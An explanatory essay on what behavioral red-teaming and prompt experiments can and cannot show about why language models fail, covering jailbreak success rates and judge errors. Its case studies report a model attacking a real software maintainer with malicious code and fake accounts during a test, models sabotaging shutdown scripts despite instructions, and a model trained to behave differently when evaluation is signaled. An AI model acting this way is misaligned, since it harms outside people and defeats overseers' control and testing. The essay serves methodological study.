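# What behavioral red-teaming can and cannot show about why language models fail

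## Red-teaming from outside and what counts as a mechanism

Behavioral red-teaming means searching for harmful or unwanted behavior in a language model (a system such as ChatGPT that replies to text with text) by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The name comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy. Early practice was informal. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 practitioners in December 2022 and January 2023, including professors, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers defined the activity as limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual and dependent on an "alchemist mindset".

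Behavioral red-teamers can see what a model does. They often explain that behavior by a cause inside the model, such as its attention filling up, its taking on a role, or its identity collapsing. Whether outputs alone can support such an explanation depends on what it claims.

In one example, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, an independent researcher with training in high-pressure interviewing had a ChatGPT model play a simulated agent inside a red-team test. After some simple questions about the model's logic and language, the researcher began sending messages containing only the word "fail". After the first, the model dropped the scenario and returned to its ordinary manner, though nobody had told it that the exercise was over. The researcher kept sending the word, and no safety guardrail triggered. The researcher describes the later replies as increasingly disoriented and unstable.

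The last of these observations are already partly interpretation, since "disoriented" is the author's reading of the replies. The author goes further by inferring that the repeated word is a "recursive contradiction" that nudges a model toward "simulated identity collapse", and that the threshold for collapse is measurable. The post also warns about therapy bots and courtroom assistants. The author acknowledges that this was a single run on a single model, that it had no statistical rigor, and that the method might not carry over to other models or prompts. These caveats concern how far the result generalizes, and they leave open whether "identity collapse" describes what happened even in that one conversation.

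### Access, jailbreaks and success rates

The author worked through a chat window. Other outside testers use an API, which lets a program send text to the model and get text back. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this kind of access "query access" and notes that it varies. Some services let the user adjust the temperature (how randomly the model chooses words) or return the probabilities of words the model might have produced, while others return only the reply. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts black-box access (sending queries and observing outputs) with white-box access to the model's weights and internal states.

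*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box evidence has the advantage of being faithful to how a system behaves in practice, because it comes from the system itself. A study of the internals of a small public model may not show how a commercial chatbot behaves.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would ordinarily refuse. The forum conversation was not one, since the author reports no forbidden request. Testers who do attempt jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as harmful compliance. This rate depends on how many replies the testers draw per request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and a rival 0.31. The method that scored 0.89 drew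 392 replies per request and had the most promising one judged, while the rival had only a single reply to judge. If each reply succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a request with a 1% chance per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 replies to each of 160 unmodified requests from one Llama 2 model at a high temperature, they reached a success rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak in an earlier survey had scored 0.88 on the same model, but with a different judge, so the comparison is rough.

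Judges also make mistakes, and their error rates can differ between the systems being compared. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is then TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case with two systems, each with a true rate of 0.5, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge misses more real successes on the first system and wrongly flags more harmless replies on the second. A researcher who saw that gap might try to explain why the second model is weaker, even though the true rates are equal.

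The requests can also be at fault. One study classified ten prompts as prohibited political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where answering would clearly violate the developer's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Researchers therefore often need to establish whether a model failed before asking why.

### What happens between prompt and reply

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. For each token it holds a long vector of numbers, which it updates through a series of layers. The vector for a given token at a given layer is an activation. Nearly all current chatbots use the transformer architecture, in which each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability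 research, write the update as follows:

activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block transforms each token's vector separately. Because the model sums the contributions of its parts, a researcher with white-box access can try to trace a result back to the parts that produced it.

Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. For the token it is currently processing, the model computes a score s_i for each token i that it can draw on. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

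a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Every weight is positive and the weights sum to one. The step then takes a weighted average, Σ a_i v_i, where a_i is the weight on token i and v_i is a vector computed from that token. If three tokens have exponentiated scores of 8, 1 and 1, their weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If a fourth token with an exponentiated score of 10 is added, the first token's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.4, although the token itself has not changed. Each layer runs many such attention heads in parallel, each with its own weights, so "the model's attention" is not a single quantity that could be full or empty.

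A conversation reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. A chat template inserts marker tokens to show where the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's turns and the assistant's turns begin. *Role embeddings making authorship more salient to LLMs*, an interim report on a proposed defense, notes that the usual format carries role information only at those markers. NIST attributes many security weaknesses in language-model applications to the related fact that instructions and data share a channel. On this account, the part that the forum author gave ChatGPT to play was just more text earlier in the sequence.

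Refusal is a trained behavior. A model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which enables it to write as many different characters. Developers then train it on ideal answers and on human preferences between answers, partly to curb harmful output. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Researchers can steer it along a single direction in activation space, though Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not fully capture how a model represents refusal. A commercial product may also run separate filter models over the conversation, and someone who sees only the replies cannot always tell whether the model or a filter produced a refusal.

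### Four kinds of claim

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the way a model's activations, the units that represent things within them, or the transformations between them are organized to produce a particular behavior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, sets a stricter standard for a mechanistic explanation. It must be localized, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by interventions, and it always holds relative to one behavior and one range of examples. Usage in the field is looser than either definition. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers use the word for different quantities in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that they also disagree about whether a mechanism's parts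 are single neurons, patterns spread over many neurons, or trajectories over time.

It helps to sort explanations of red-teaming failures by how much the tester is claiming: that a failure occurs, that a feature of the prompt causes it, that a particular processing step went wrong, or that particular internal parts of the model mediate the effect.

The easiest of these to show is that a failure occurs, because one documented instance is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an existence proof, and their criticisms of success rates do not apply to it. If the forum account is accurate, a ChatGPT model once left an assigned scenario after receiving the word "fail". We cannot estimate a rate from this conversation, because one exit in one trial is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from 2.5% to 100% at the usual 95% confidence level. There is therefore no basis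 yet for talking about a measurable threshold. It is also debatable whether the exit was a failure, since the scenario was a test and examiners announce "fail" when a test is over.

An input-level claim holds that some feature of the prompt changes how often the behavior occurs, other things held fixed. In the forum case, the claim would be that repeating a contradictory word makes the model abandon its role. The post offers little evidence for this because it includes no comparison. A different one-word message, or a few more turns of ordinary conversation, might have had the same effect. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared models with and without an assigned persona and found that, as dialogues went on, the models with personas handled unsafe requests more like those without. How much such drift could matter in the forum conversation depends on how long the opening questions went on,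 which the post omits.

A bigger difficulty is that the author's own chronology puts the model's exit from the role after the first "fail" and before any repetition. Repetition might explain the odd replies that followed, but it cannot explain the exit, which is the event that "identity collapse" most naturally describes.

A functional claim specifies which intermediate step failed, but not where in the network it happened. With harmful requests, for instance, a model might fail to recognize the harm, or recognize it and comply anyway. The forum author's phrase amounts to a functional claim that the model could no longer maintain its assigned identity. But the same transcript would result if the model had kept track of the role and treated "fail" as the signal to stop playing it. A tester could partly test this from outside, for example by asking the model to resume the role and checking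 whether it got the details right. Even a flawless resumption would be hard to interpret, because the earlier conversation is still in the input and the model could rebuild the role from that text even if it had lost track of it in between.

A component-level claim attributes a behavior to particular activations, attention heads or layers. Supporting one requires finding a candidate component, altering it and checking that the behavior changes as predicted. A ChatGPT user can't do any of this, and more conversations would not supply the missing evidence, because two models with identical input–output behavior can run radically different computations, as Barez and colleagues point out. They describe behavioral methods such as red-teaming as not designed to reveal internal computation.

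Some red-teamers make component-level claims regardless. *How DeepSeek Collapsed Under Recursive Load*, another forum post, reports a test from around June 20, 2025, in which a DeepSeek model received five prompts meant to frustrate its attempts to classify the user. By the fifth, the model had placed the user in an "unclassifiable entity tier" and said it could not model them. The post concludes that this "proves" a limit on the model's "interpretive graph". The procedure neither located nor measured such a graph, and interpretability researchers have no standard object by that name. The test only showed that the model would say it could not define the user when pressed to say so. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so examining the model's internals was at least possible in principle.

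Each of these claims is stronger than the last, but evidence for a stronger one does not automatically settle the weaker ones. A researcher may alter an activation, watch refusals disappear, and still not know whether the change disturbed the model's recognition of harm or its response to it. Barez and colleagues make the related point about their own field that showing an intervention changes a behavior is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

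*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) objects to sorting claims this way at all. It calls the dichotomy between behavioral and mechanistic approaches misleading at best, because the search for a mechanism usually starts with a description of a behavior that needs explaining, and behavioral work can catalogue the features that any explanation must cover. This seems right, and it is the best argument for posts like the forum author's. A model dropping a role after a one-word verdict is worth investigating, and the only problem is stating a hypothesis about the cause as if it had been observed too.

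### Two informal labels

The terms "attention saturation" and "role assimilation" also make it easy to move from observing a failure to claiming its cause. People use the first for safety failures they blame on long or crowded context, and the second for failures they blame on the model taking on an assigned role. Neither term has an agreed definition or an identifiable first use as a name for a safety failure.

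The closest defined term to the first is "context saturation", which *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces for the decline in reasoning that occurs when extraneous tokens drown out the relevant information. The paper distinguishes this from positional bias, a model's tendency to favor the beginning and end of its input, because under context saturation performance should collapse even when the key information is in the best possible place. The definition concerns reasoning, so applying it to refusals would require a further argument. In the experiments, adding irrelevant tokens worsened performance, which is good support for an input-level claim. The claim that the model's "working memory" has overflowed is a functional one and goes beyond that evidence.

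The term "attention saturation" is ambiguous, even though attention itself is a definite computation with weights that anyone who has the model can read. It could mean that the input is too long, that attention is spread too thinly, or that attention is locked onto one spot, and the last two are close to opposites. *LongGuard* (2026) measured attention weights in safety filters reading long inputs and found that the share going to the unsafe passage shrank as the filler text around it grew. A red-teamer who sees only that a long prompt worked better than a short one has not measured attention.

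"Role assimilation" also has related terms in the literature, but their meanings differ. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses "collapse" for damage to a model's capacity to keep personas distinct and coherent. It distinguishes this from reweighting, in which that capacity stays intact and the model favors a darker character, and it concedes that one well-known internal finding, a "toxic persona" feature, could reflect either. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) pairs "persona collapse" with homogenization, meaning that supposedly different personas come out alike. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) showed that persona can be measured internally by tracking a model's drift away from its default character over a conversation. In the forum author's "persona collapse", the model instead gave up its assigned role and returned to the default assistant, which is roughly what someone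 worried about role assimilation would hope to see.

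## What a controlled experiment on prompts can establish

Suppose a model often complies with harmful requests when the prompt assigns it a role and also opens with several pages of unrelated text. One red-teamer blames role assimilation and another blames attention saturation. Before debating what happens inside the model, they can vary the prompt to test whether the role matters, whether the long opening matters, and whether either matters only when the other is present.

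### Random assignment

The tester takes a set of harmful requests and flips a coin before each trial to decide whether to add the role. Let Y(1) be the outcome the trial would have with the role and Y(0) the outcome without it, where 1 means a failure and 0 means none. The average effect of the role is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Each trial shows only one of the two outcomes. But because a coin flip decided which trials included the role, those trials do not differ systematically from the others in request difficulty, time of day or server load. The difference between the two observed failure rates therefore estimates the role's average causal effect. Medical trials rely on the same argument, which does not require knowing how the patient or the model works internally.

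Language models are in some ways easier to experiment on than patients. If the product's memory feature is off, a new conversation carries nothing over from the previous one, so the tester can send the same request both with and without the role. The order of the prompts should still be random, because the service may change during the test. If the tester ran all the plain prompts in the morning and all the role prompts in the afternoon, a change between the two batches could be mistaken for an effect of the role. Shuffling the order spreads any such change over both conditions.

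The experiment changes the input text and measures the deployed system's output. That system includes the model, the operator's instructions, the sampling settings and any filters, as they were on the days of the test. The average also depends on which requests the tester chose and on the words that assigned the role. Testing a single sentence shows only the effect of that sentence, so a tester who wants to make a claim about roles could draw at random from twenty differently worded ones.

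### Two components at once

To study the role and the long opening together, the tester can run all four combinations (a factorial design). The following numbers are invented, with 200 independent trials for each combination.

| | No long opening | Long opening |
|---|---|---|
| **No role** | 2% fail (p00) | 10% fail (p01) |
| **Role** | 4% fail (p10) | 60% fail (p11) |

On its own the role adds 2 points, and on its own the opening adds 8. A tester who tried them one at a time and added up the results would expect 12% of trials to fail with both present, when in fact 60% do. The interaction measures this discrepancy. It is the effect of the role when the opening is there, minus the effect of the role when it is not:

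(p11 − p01) − (p10 − p00) = (60 − 10) − (4 − 2) = 48 points

Each observed rate p has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/200. The four cells are independent, so their variances add, even for the rates that are subtracted. The sum is 0.00194 and its square root is 0.044. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±9 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for an interaction of 48 points.

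The average effect of the role across the two columns is (2 + 50)/2 = 26 points. This figure is correct, but few people would want it, because the role does not add 26 points in either column. The average is also easier to estimate than the interaction. Its interval is half as wide, so a tester needs four times as many trials to estimate the interaction as precisely. Small red-teaming studies can therefore often detect that something in a prompt matters, but not whether its parts work together.

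Whether two features interact can also depend on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. If the last cell had shown 20% instead of 60%, the role would have doubled the failure rate in both columns. There would then be no interaction in ratios, but the formula would still give 8 percentage points. With the invented 60%, there is an interaction on both scales, because the role doubles the rate in one column and multiplies it by six in the other. When effects are smaller, researchers who claim that two features "combine" should specify the scale.

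### Repeating the same request

The calculation assumed 200 independent trials per cell. Testers often use fewer requests and send each one many times, and those repeats are not independent. If a model nearly always refuses one request and nearly always answers another, the tenth reply to either adds little to the first nine. Statisticians call such a group of related trials a cluster. With m repeats per request, and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of two repeats of the same request, the variance grows by a factor of

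1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 20 requests are sent 10 times each and responses to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times what it would be with independent trials. The 200 trials then give as much information as about 36 independent ones. If each cell has its own requests, the interval around the interaction widens from ±9 to about ±20 points.

A better plan is to put the same 20 requests through all four cells, calculate the interaction separately for each request, and base the interval on how much those 20 numbers vary. This cancels out differences in the requests' baseline risk. Ten thousand replies to one request would measure that request's failure rate very precisely but would not show how results vary across requests.

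### Replaying the AISI incident

A recent investigation shows how much a prompt experiment can establish when it tests a particular explanation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, that the usual cyber safeguards were off, and that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*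 (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

During that run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This suggests a fairly innocent explanation, that the model mistook a real person for a simulated one. The alternative is that it would have attacked even if it had known the person was real. These explanations predict different behavior once the model has the correct information, so AISI's researchers supplied it.

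Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, used compaction, a routine in which a model on a long task replaces its growing history with a summary. They took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications in randomly chosen combinations. These included statements that the connections ran over the live public internet, that the accounts had existed long before the exercise, and that the planned actions would have consequences for real people. From each edited summary, the model either resumed the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating the results of its actions, or answered a direct question about the maintainer. The researchers ran the task 25 times at each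 of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, which puts the underlying rate at 86% or higher with 95% confidence. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

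This is strong evidence that the innocent explanation is at least incomplete. If missing information had caused the attack, supplying it should have lowered the attack rate. The experiment also shows that the prompt could change the model's behavior, since adding one section cut the rate from 100% to 12%.

The design cannot show what that section would do on its own. The researchers added it only on top of all 16 clarifications, so there is no cell with the command and no clarifications, and the interaction formula needs all four cells. The command might have worked equally well alone, or it might have worked only in combination with the clarifications. A rate of 100% also hides partial effects. The clarifications could have considerably weakened the model's tendency to attack, but not enough to change the outcome in any of 25 runs.

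The results of nine runs in 43 and 25 in 25 do not conflict, because they measure different things. The 43 runs started from the beginning of the exercise, and most never left its limits. The replays all start from a single transcript, which AISI selected because it was the worst, at a moment when the attack was already under way. They estimate how hard it is to stop Mythos 5 once it has reached that point, not how often it gets there.

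Järviniemi and colleagues also make the functional claim that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of justification that they judged clearly invalid, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a configuration file for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 gave such justifications more often than any other model in the comparison, and all of them favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The model also became more likely to say this as an attack went on, but a separate model that reviewed the new evidence in 25 runs found that it supported this conclusion in only one.

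The pattern is suggestive, especially because the errors are one-sided. But comparing what the model did with what it said is a weak experiment, because asking whether an attack would harm a real person introduces the subject of harm, while the instruction to carry on with the task does not. Across models, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Perhaps Mythos 5 recognized the harm and reasoned its way to attacking anyway, or perhaps in many runs it didn't consider harm until asked. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between answers and behavior remained in three.

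One transcript is limited evidence, so the researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 went through each scenario five times, so its 500 runs are clustered. Treating them as independent gives an interval of about ±4 points around the 60%. If the five repeats of a scenario always agreed, the interval would be nearly ±10 points, so the correct width is somewhere between the two.

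Comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 5.5 does not establish that Anthropic fixed the problem, because the comparison was not a randomized experiment on otherwise identical models. Suspicion of being in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) also appeared much more often in runs of the newer Claude models than in runs of Mythos 5, where it appeared in only 2%. AISI's researchers say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at detecting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

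The seriousness of the original conduct is less disputed. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarizes Anthropic's verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty. However, the two organizations shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement should not count as two independent results.

### The shutdown-resistance dispute

A year earlier, the same kind of experiment had been central to a disagreement about a much simpler task. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, had models work through a series of easy math problems on a computer. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working, in some runs even though they had been told to allow the shutdown. Many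 readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which offered a more mundane explanation. The model had been told to finish the problems and to permit a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them, but not which instruction took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda rewrote the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

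Palisade gave a fuller answer that September in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish. Over more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, they varied how clearly and strongly the prompt told the model to allow the shutdown. They agreed that the wording mattered a great deal, but some models still interfered with the shutdown mechanism when explicitly told not to, in up to 97% of trials (95% interval, 96% to 98%). Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most authoritative instructions.

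The two results are compatible. Rajamanoharan and Nanda showed that changing the wording was enough to remove the behavior in three models, which is hard to reconcile with a survival drive that overrides clear instructions. Palisade showed that this does not hold for every model and every explicit instruction. Neither result measures self-preservation. The clarified prompt removed an ambiguity but also emphasized compliance more, and a model with some tendency to preserve itself might still obey a firm order. Conversely, a model that resists a clear instruction may only be fixated on finishing its math problems, which is roughly how Palisade's own paper describes the behavior.

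A more direct test would keep the conflict between the instructions the same and vary what the script shuts down. In half the trials it would shut down the model itself, and in the other half it would shut down another machine equally necessary to the task. If the model sabotages the script to preserve itself, it should do so more often when it is the target. If it does so to finish the task, the rates should be about the same. Even a higher rate when the model is the target would establish only that the model responds to what the prompt says about its own survival.

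### Judges that miscount

All of these designs compare failure rates, so they depend on someone or something to decide what counts as a failure. If the judge makes errors at the same rates in every cell, the damage is limited. The earlier formula for a judge's measured rate, with TPR for real failures caught and FPR for false alarms, then gives

measured effect = (TPR − FPR) × true effect

A judge that catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 20% of harmless replies would shrink the measured size of the hypothetical interaction from 48 points to about 29, but wouldn't change its sign.

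Judging errors that differ between conditions can create an apparent effect where none exists, as with Chouldechova and colleagues' two equally vulnerable systems. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies in ordinary prose and 11% of harmless replies in the voice of a fictional villain. A role that never produced real harm would then appear to raise the failure rate by 10 percentage points. Randomization doesn't prevent this, because the role did cause the higher score, by making the judge err more often.

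Errors of this kind are common. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The researchers then had eight automated judges from this literature score the same outputs. For one automated attack on two Llama models, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge and the model. One of the researchers labeled the same replies by hand and got 4.2% and 5.0%. One judge rated the older model as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%, a gap that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests), and another rated the newer one as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%).

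The second of those gaps arose mainly because the judge, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged refusals as harmful. Of the 34 replies from the newer model that it flagged but the human labels did not count as harmful, 32 were refusals, mostly to help make bombs or other weapons. The tool looked only at the reply, so the mention of a bomb seems to have been enough to trigger a flag. In a prompt experiment that used this judge, any component that led the model to repeat the request while declining it would look like a successful attack.

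The measured success rate also depends on the scoring rule. When Wan and colleagues counted every rating of 3 or higher on one judge's five-point scale as a success, the rate was 4.6%. Counting only the top score, an established convention in the field, gave 1.3% from the same ratings.

Very large effects can survive disagreement among judges. Every judge found that switching off refusal inside the model produced far more harmful replies than the prompt attack did, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points depending on the judge. The judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies to the prompt attack, but the other 112 contained most of the replies that the human labels counted as real successes. A small effect would therefore have to be found largely among the replies the judges disagreed on. The human labels come from a single annotator and are a reference point more than a ground truth.

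A model used as a judge can also be related to the models it judges. Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to classify every run, and Opus 5 was also one of the models tested. The classifier is unlikely to explain a difference between 100% and 12%, but it might explain a difference of a few points between two Claude models.

### Attacks kept because they worked

Red-teamers try many prompts and keep the ones that succeed. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it tends to overstate how often a prompt causes them. If 100 prompt variants all have a true failure rate of 10% and each is tested 20 times, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will fail in 30% or more of its tests. A tester who reports that variant's score overstates its failure rate at least threefold, and may go on to devise a theory about why it seems to fail more often than the others.

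The remedy takes little work. After choosing a variant, the tester runs it again on new trials, ideally with requests that weren't used to choose it, and reports only the second result. In the invented example, the 30% would fall back to about 10%. Dropping requests also biases the result. If a tester drops the ones on which an attack did nothing, the average will cover only requests picked for their weakness to that attack.

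### Changes that come in bundles

Assigning a role also makes a prompt longer. It may also change how the prompt addresses the model, introduce a fictional setting, and move the harmful request further from the start. If failures increase, the experiment has shown only that the role and these other changes together increased them. Calling the effect "role assimilation" attributes it to the role alone.

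To test the effect of one ingredient in a prompt, researchers usually compare it with a control prompt that keeps everything else the same. For example, the control might be a passage of the same length and style that describes a character without asking the model to become it. Factorial studies of roleplay prompts and designs that separate input length from dilution both build on this idea. No control is perfect, because changing one feature of a sentence always changes others, so several controls with different faults are more convincing than a single good one.

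When an experiment compares models, other settings may differ along with the model without the experimenter knowing. In March 2026, Galip Erdem, an independent researcher, ran four models 100 times each on the same automated task, with the prompt and the target held constant. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), he discloses that he later audited his code and found that three of the models had run at a temperature of 0.3, while the Claude model had run at the default of 1.0 because his program never sent a temperature to Anthropic's service. The models he reached over the internet also saw only about the last five exchanges of each conversation, whereas the one on his own computer saw everything. Any difference between the models' results could have come from these settings.

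### The model and the service around it

The audit also found a more serious error. An earlier draft of the study had reported a 42% refusal rate for the Claude model and no refusals for the other three. That difference would have been interesting, and it could have been attributed to Anthropic's safety training. But when Erdem read the logs in full, he found that all 91 supposed refusals contained the same short error message indicating that Anthropic's servers were overloaded, so the model had never received those requests.

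The mistake came from one rule in his program, which logged nearly every error from Anthropic's service as a refusal. These errors affected only 91 of 1,135 calls (8%), but they cut short 39 of the 100 Claude runs. The other 61 runs all completed the task, so the model's completion rate was 61% if the interrupted runs count and 100% if they don't, and neither figure reflects caution by the model. The program would also have logged a block by Google's or OpenAI's content filters as a refusal by the model, though no such block occurred in these runs. The corrected study reports no refusals that persisted after the program's automatic reminder that the task was authorized.

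Erdem had also tested the models one after another, with all the Claude runs in a single night. If he had mixed the four models over the whole 60 hours, the overload would probably have affected a smaller share of the Claude runs, and a burst of identical "refusals" from one stretch of time would have looked suspicious much sooner.

A company can replace the model behind a product's name without telling anyone, so a tester who compares this week's prompt with last week's may be comparing two models. Mixing the conditions over time also protects the comparison from such updates, and sending a few fixed prompts throughout the test can reveal a change. Where a developer offers dated versions of a model, as Anthropic did for the one Erdem used, naming the exact version helps too. It does not cover the filters around the model, which the company can change separately.

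Filters and routers (programs that decide which model handles a request) raise a different problem. The experiment can correctly identify what caused a failure but mislead researchers about how it happened. Suppose adding a role to a prompt causes a router to send the request to a weaker model, which complies. The role did cause the failure, which is the correct answer for a regulator or customer who cares about the product. But a researcher who explains the failure by what the role did to "the model" is mistaken, because two models were involved and the role may not have affected either in the way the theory supposes.

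AISI dealt with part of this by switching off the cyber misuse filters in its replays, so that the behavior it saw came from the models themselves. But when the investigators worked from summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, they found statements refusing to continue the task in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model. A similar refusal had appeared in the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues believe these refusals came from a separate model that writes the summaries and was declining to summarize. An outside tester who saw only the summary would have had good reason to report that the tested model had refused and then attacked anyway.

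## Why one pattern of behavior fits several mechanisms

Suppose the judge is accurate, no filter or router intervenes, and random assignment shows that adding a certain role to a harmful request cuts the refusal rate from 98% to 27%. The claim that adding the role caused the drop is then about as secure as such claims get. The tester still does not know what the role did inside the model, and more trials of the same prompts will not reveal it.

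The argument for this has four steps:

1. A red-team test yields a finite set of prompts and the replies to them.
2. A proposed mechanism bears on those replies only through the probabilities it gives them.
3. Two different mechanisms can give the same probabilities to every reply in the set.
4. Evidence favors one explanation over another only if the two give it different probabilities, so these replies cannot favor either mechanism.

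Philosophers call this underdetermination. Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalizes the third step in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ about a model are equivalent under a test if P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every dataset D the test could produce. To show that such equivalence can occur in practice, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signaled an evaluation. Its behavior diverged when the prompt only implied one. A test using only openly labeled evaluations could not have distinguished this model from one that always complies.

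The mechanisms are equivalent only on the prompts in the test, and a new prompt may distinguish between them. A small invented model illustrates how much a tester can learn from new prompts.

### Three ways to lose a refusal

Let the probability of refusing depend on three numbers:

P(refuse) = σ(g·h − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The harm signal h is how harmful the model rates the request. The gain g is how much that signal counts toward refusal, and the threshold b is how much it takes to trigger a refusal. With h = 6, g = 1 and b = 2, the expression in brackets is 4 and the model refuses 98% of the time.

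The role might lower the harm signal by 5, so that the model only partly detects the harm. It might cut the gain to a sixth, so that the model detects the harm but gives it little weight. Or it might raise the threshold by 5. Each change brings the bracket to −1 and the refusal rate to 27%.

| | No role | Signal lowered by 5 | Gain cut to 1/6 | Threshold raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal, original request (h = 6)** | 98% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
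| **Refusal, graver request (h = 12)** | over 99% | 99% | 50% | 99% |
| **Harm rating of original request, if it reads h** | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

A more serious request distinguishes reduced gain from a lowered signal or a raised threshold. If h is 12 before the role has any effect, a model with reduced gain refuses half the time, while a model with either of the other two changes refuses 99% of the time. But no request, however serious, can distinguish a lowered signal from a raised threshold, because (h − 5) − b and h − (b + 5) are equal.

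Even the success with the gain account assumes that the role subtracts a fixed amount from the signal. If the role cut the signal to a sixth instead, the graver request would also give 50%. The graver request therefore tests whether the role subtracts or scales. A tester also cannot determine h from a request, so in practice it would take many requests, ranked from mild to severe, to see whether the role shifts the point at which refusals begin or makes them increase more gradually with severity.

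The tester could also ask the model to rate the request's harmfulness. If the role lowered the signal, the rating should drop from 6 to 1; otherwise it should stay at 6. This test works only if the rating depends on the same h as the refusal. The model might use different signals to rate harm and to decide whether to help, and interpretability researchers have found partly separate representations of harmfulness and refusal. Asking for a rating might also restore a signal that the role had suppressed, a problem AISI's replays had too. A rating that stays at 6 therefore fits all three accounts, and more ratings cannot confirm that the rating and the refusal depend on the same signal.

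### A real model with a misplaced threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found something close to the raised-threshold case in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. They asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The conclusion followed in half the cases, but the model answered "yes" every time. Anyone reading those answers would reasonably conclude that the model could not tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

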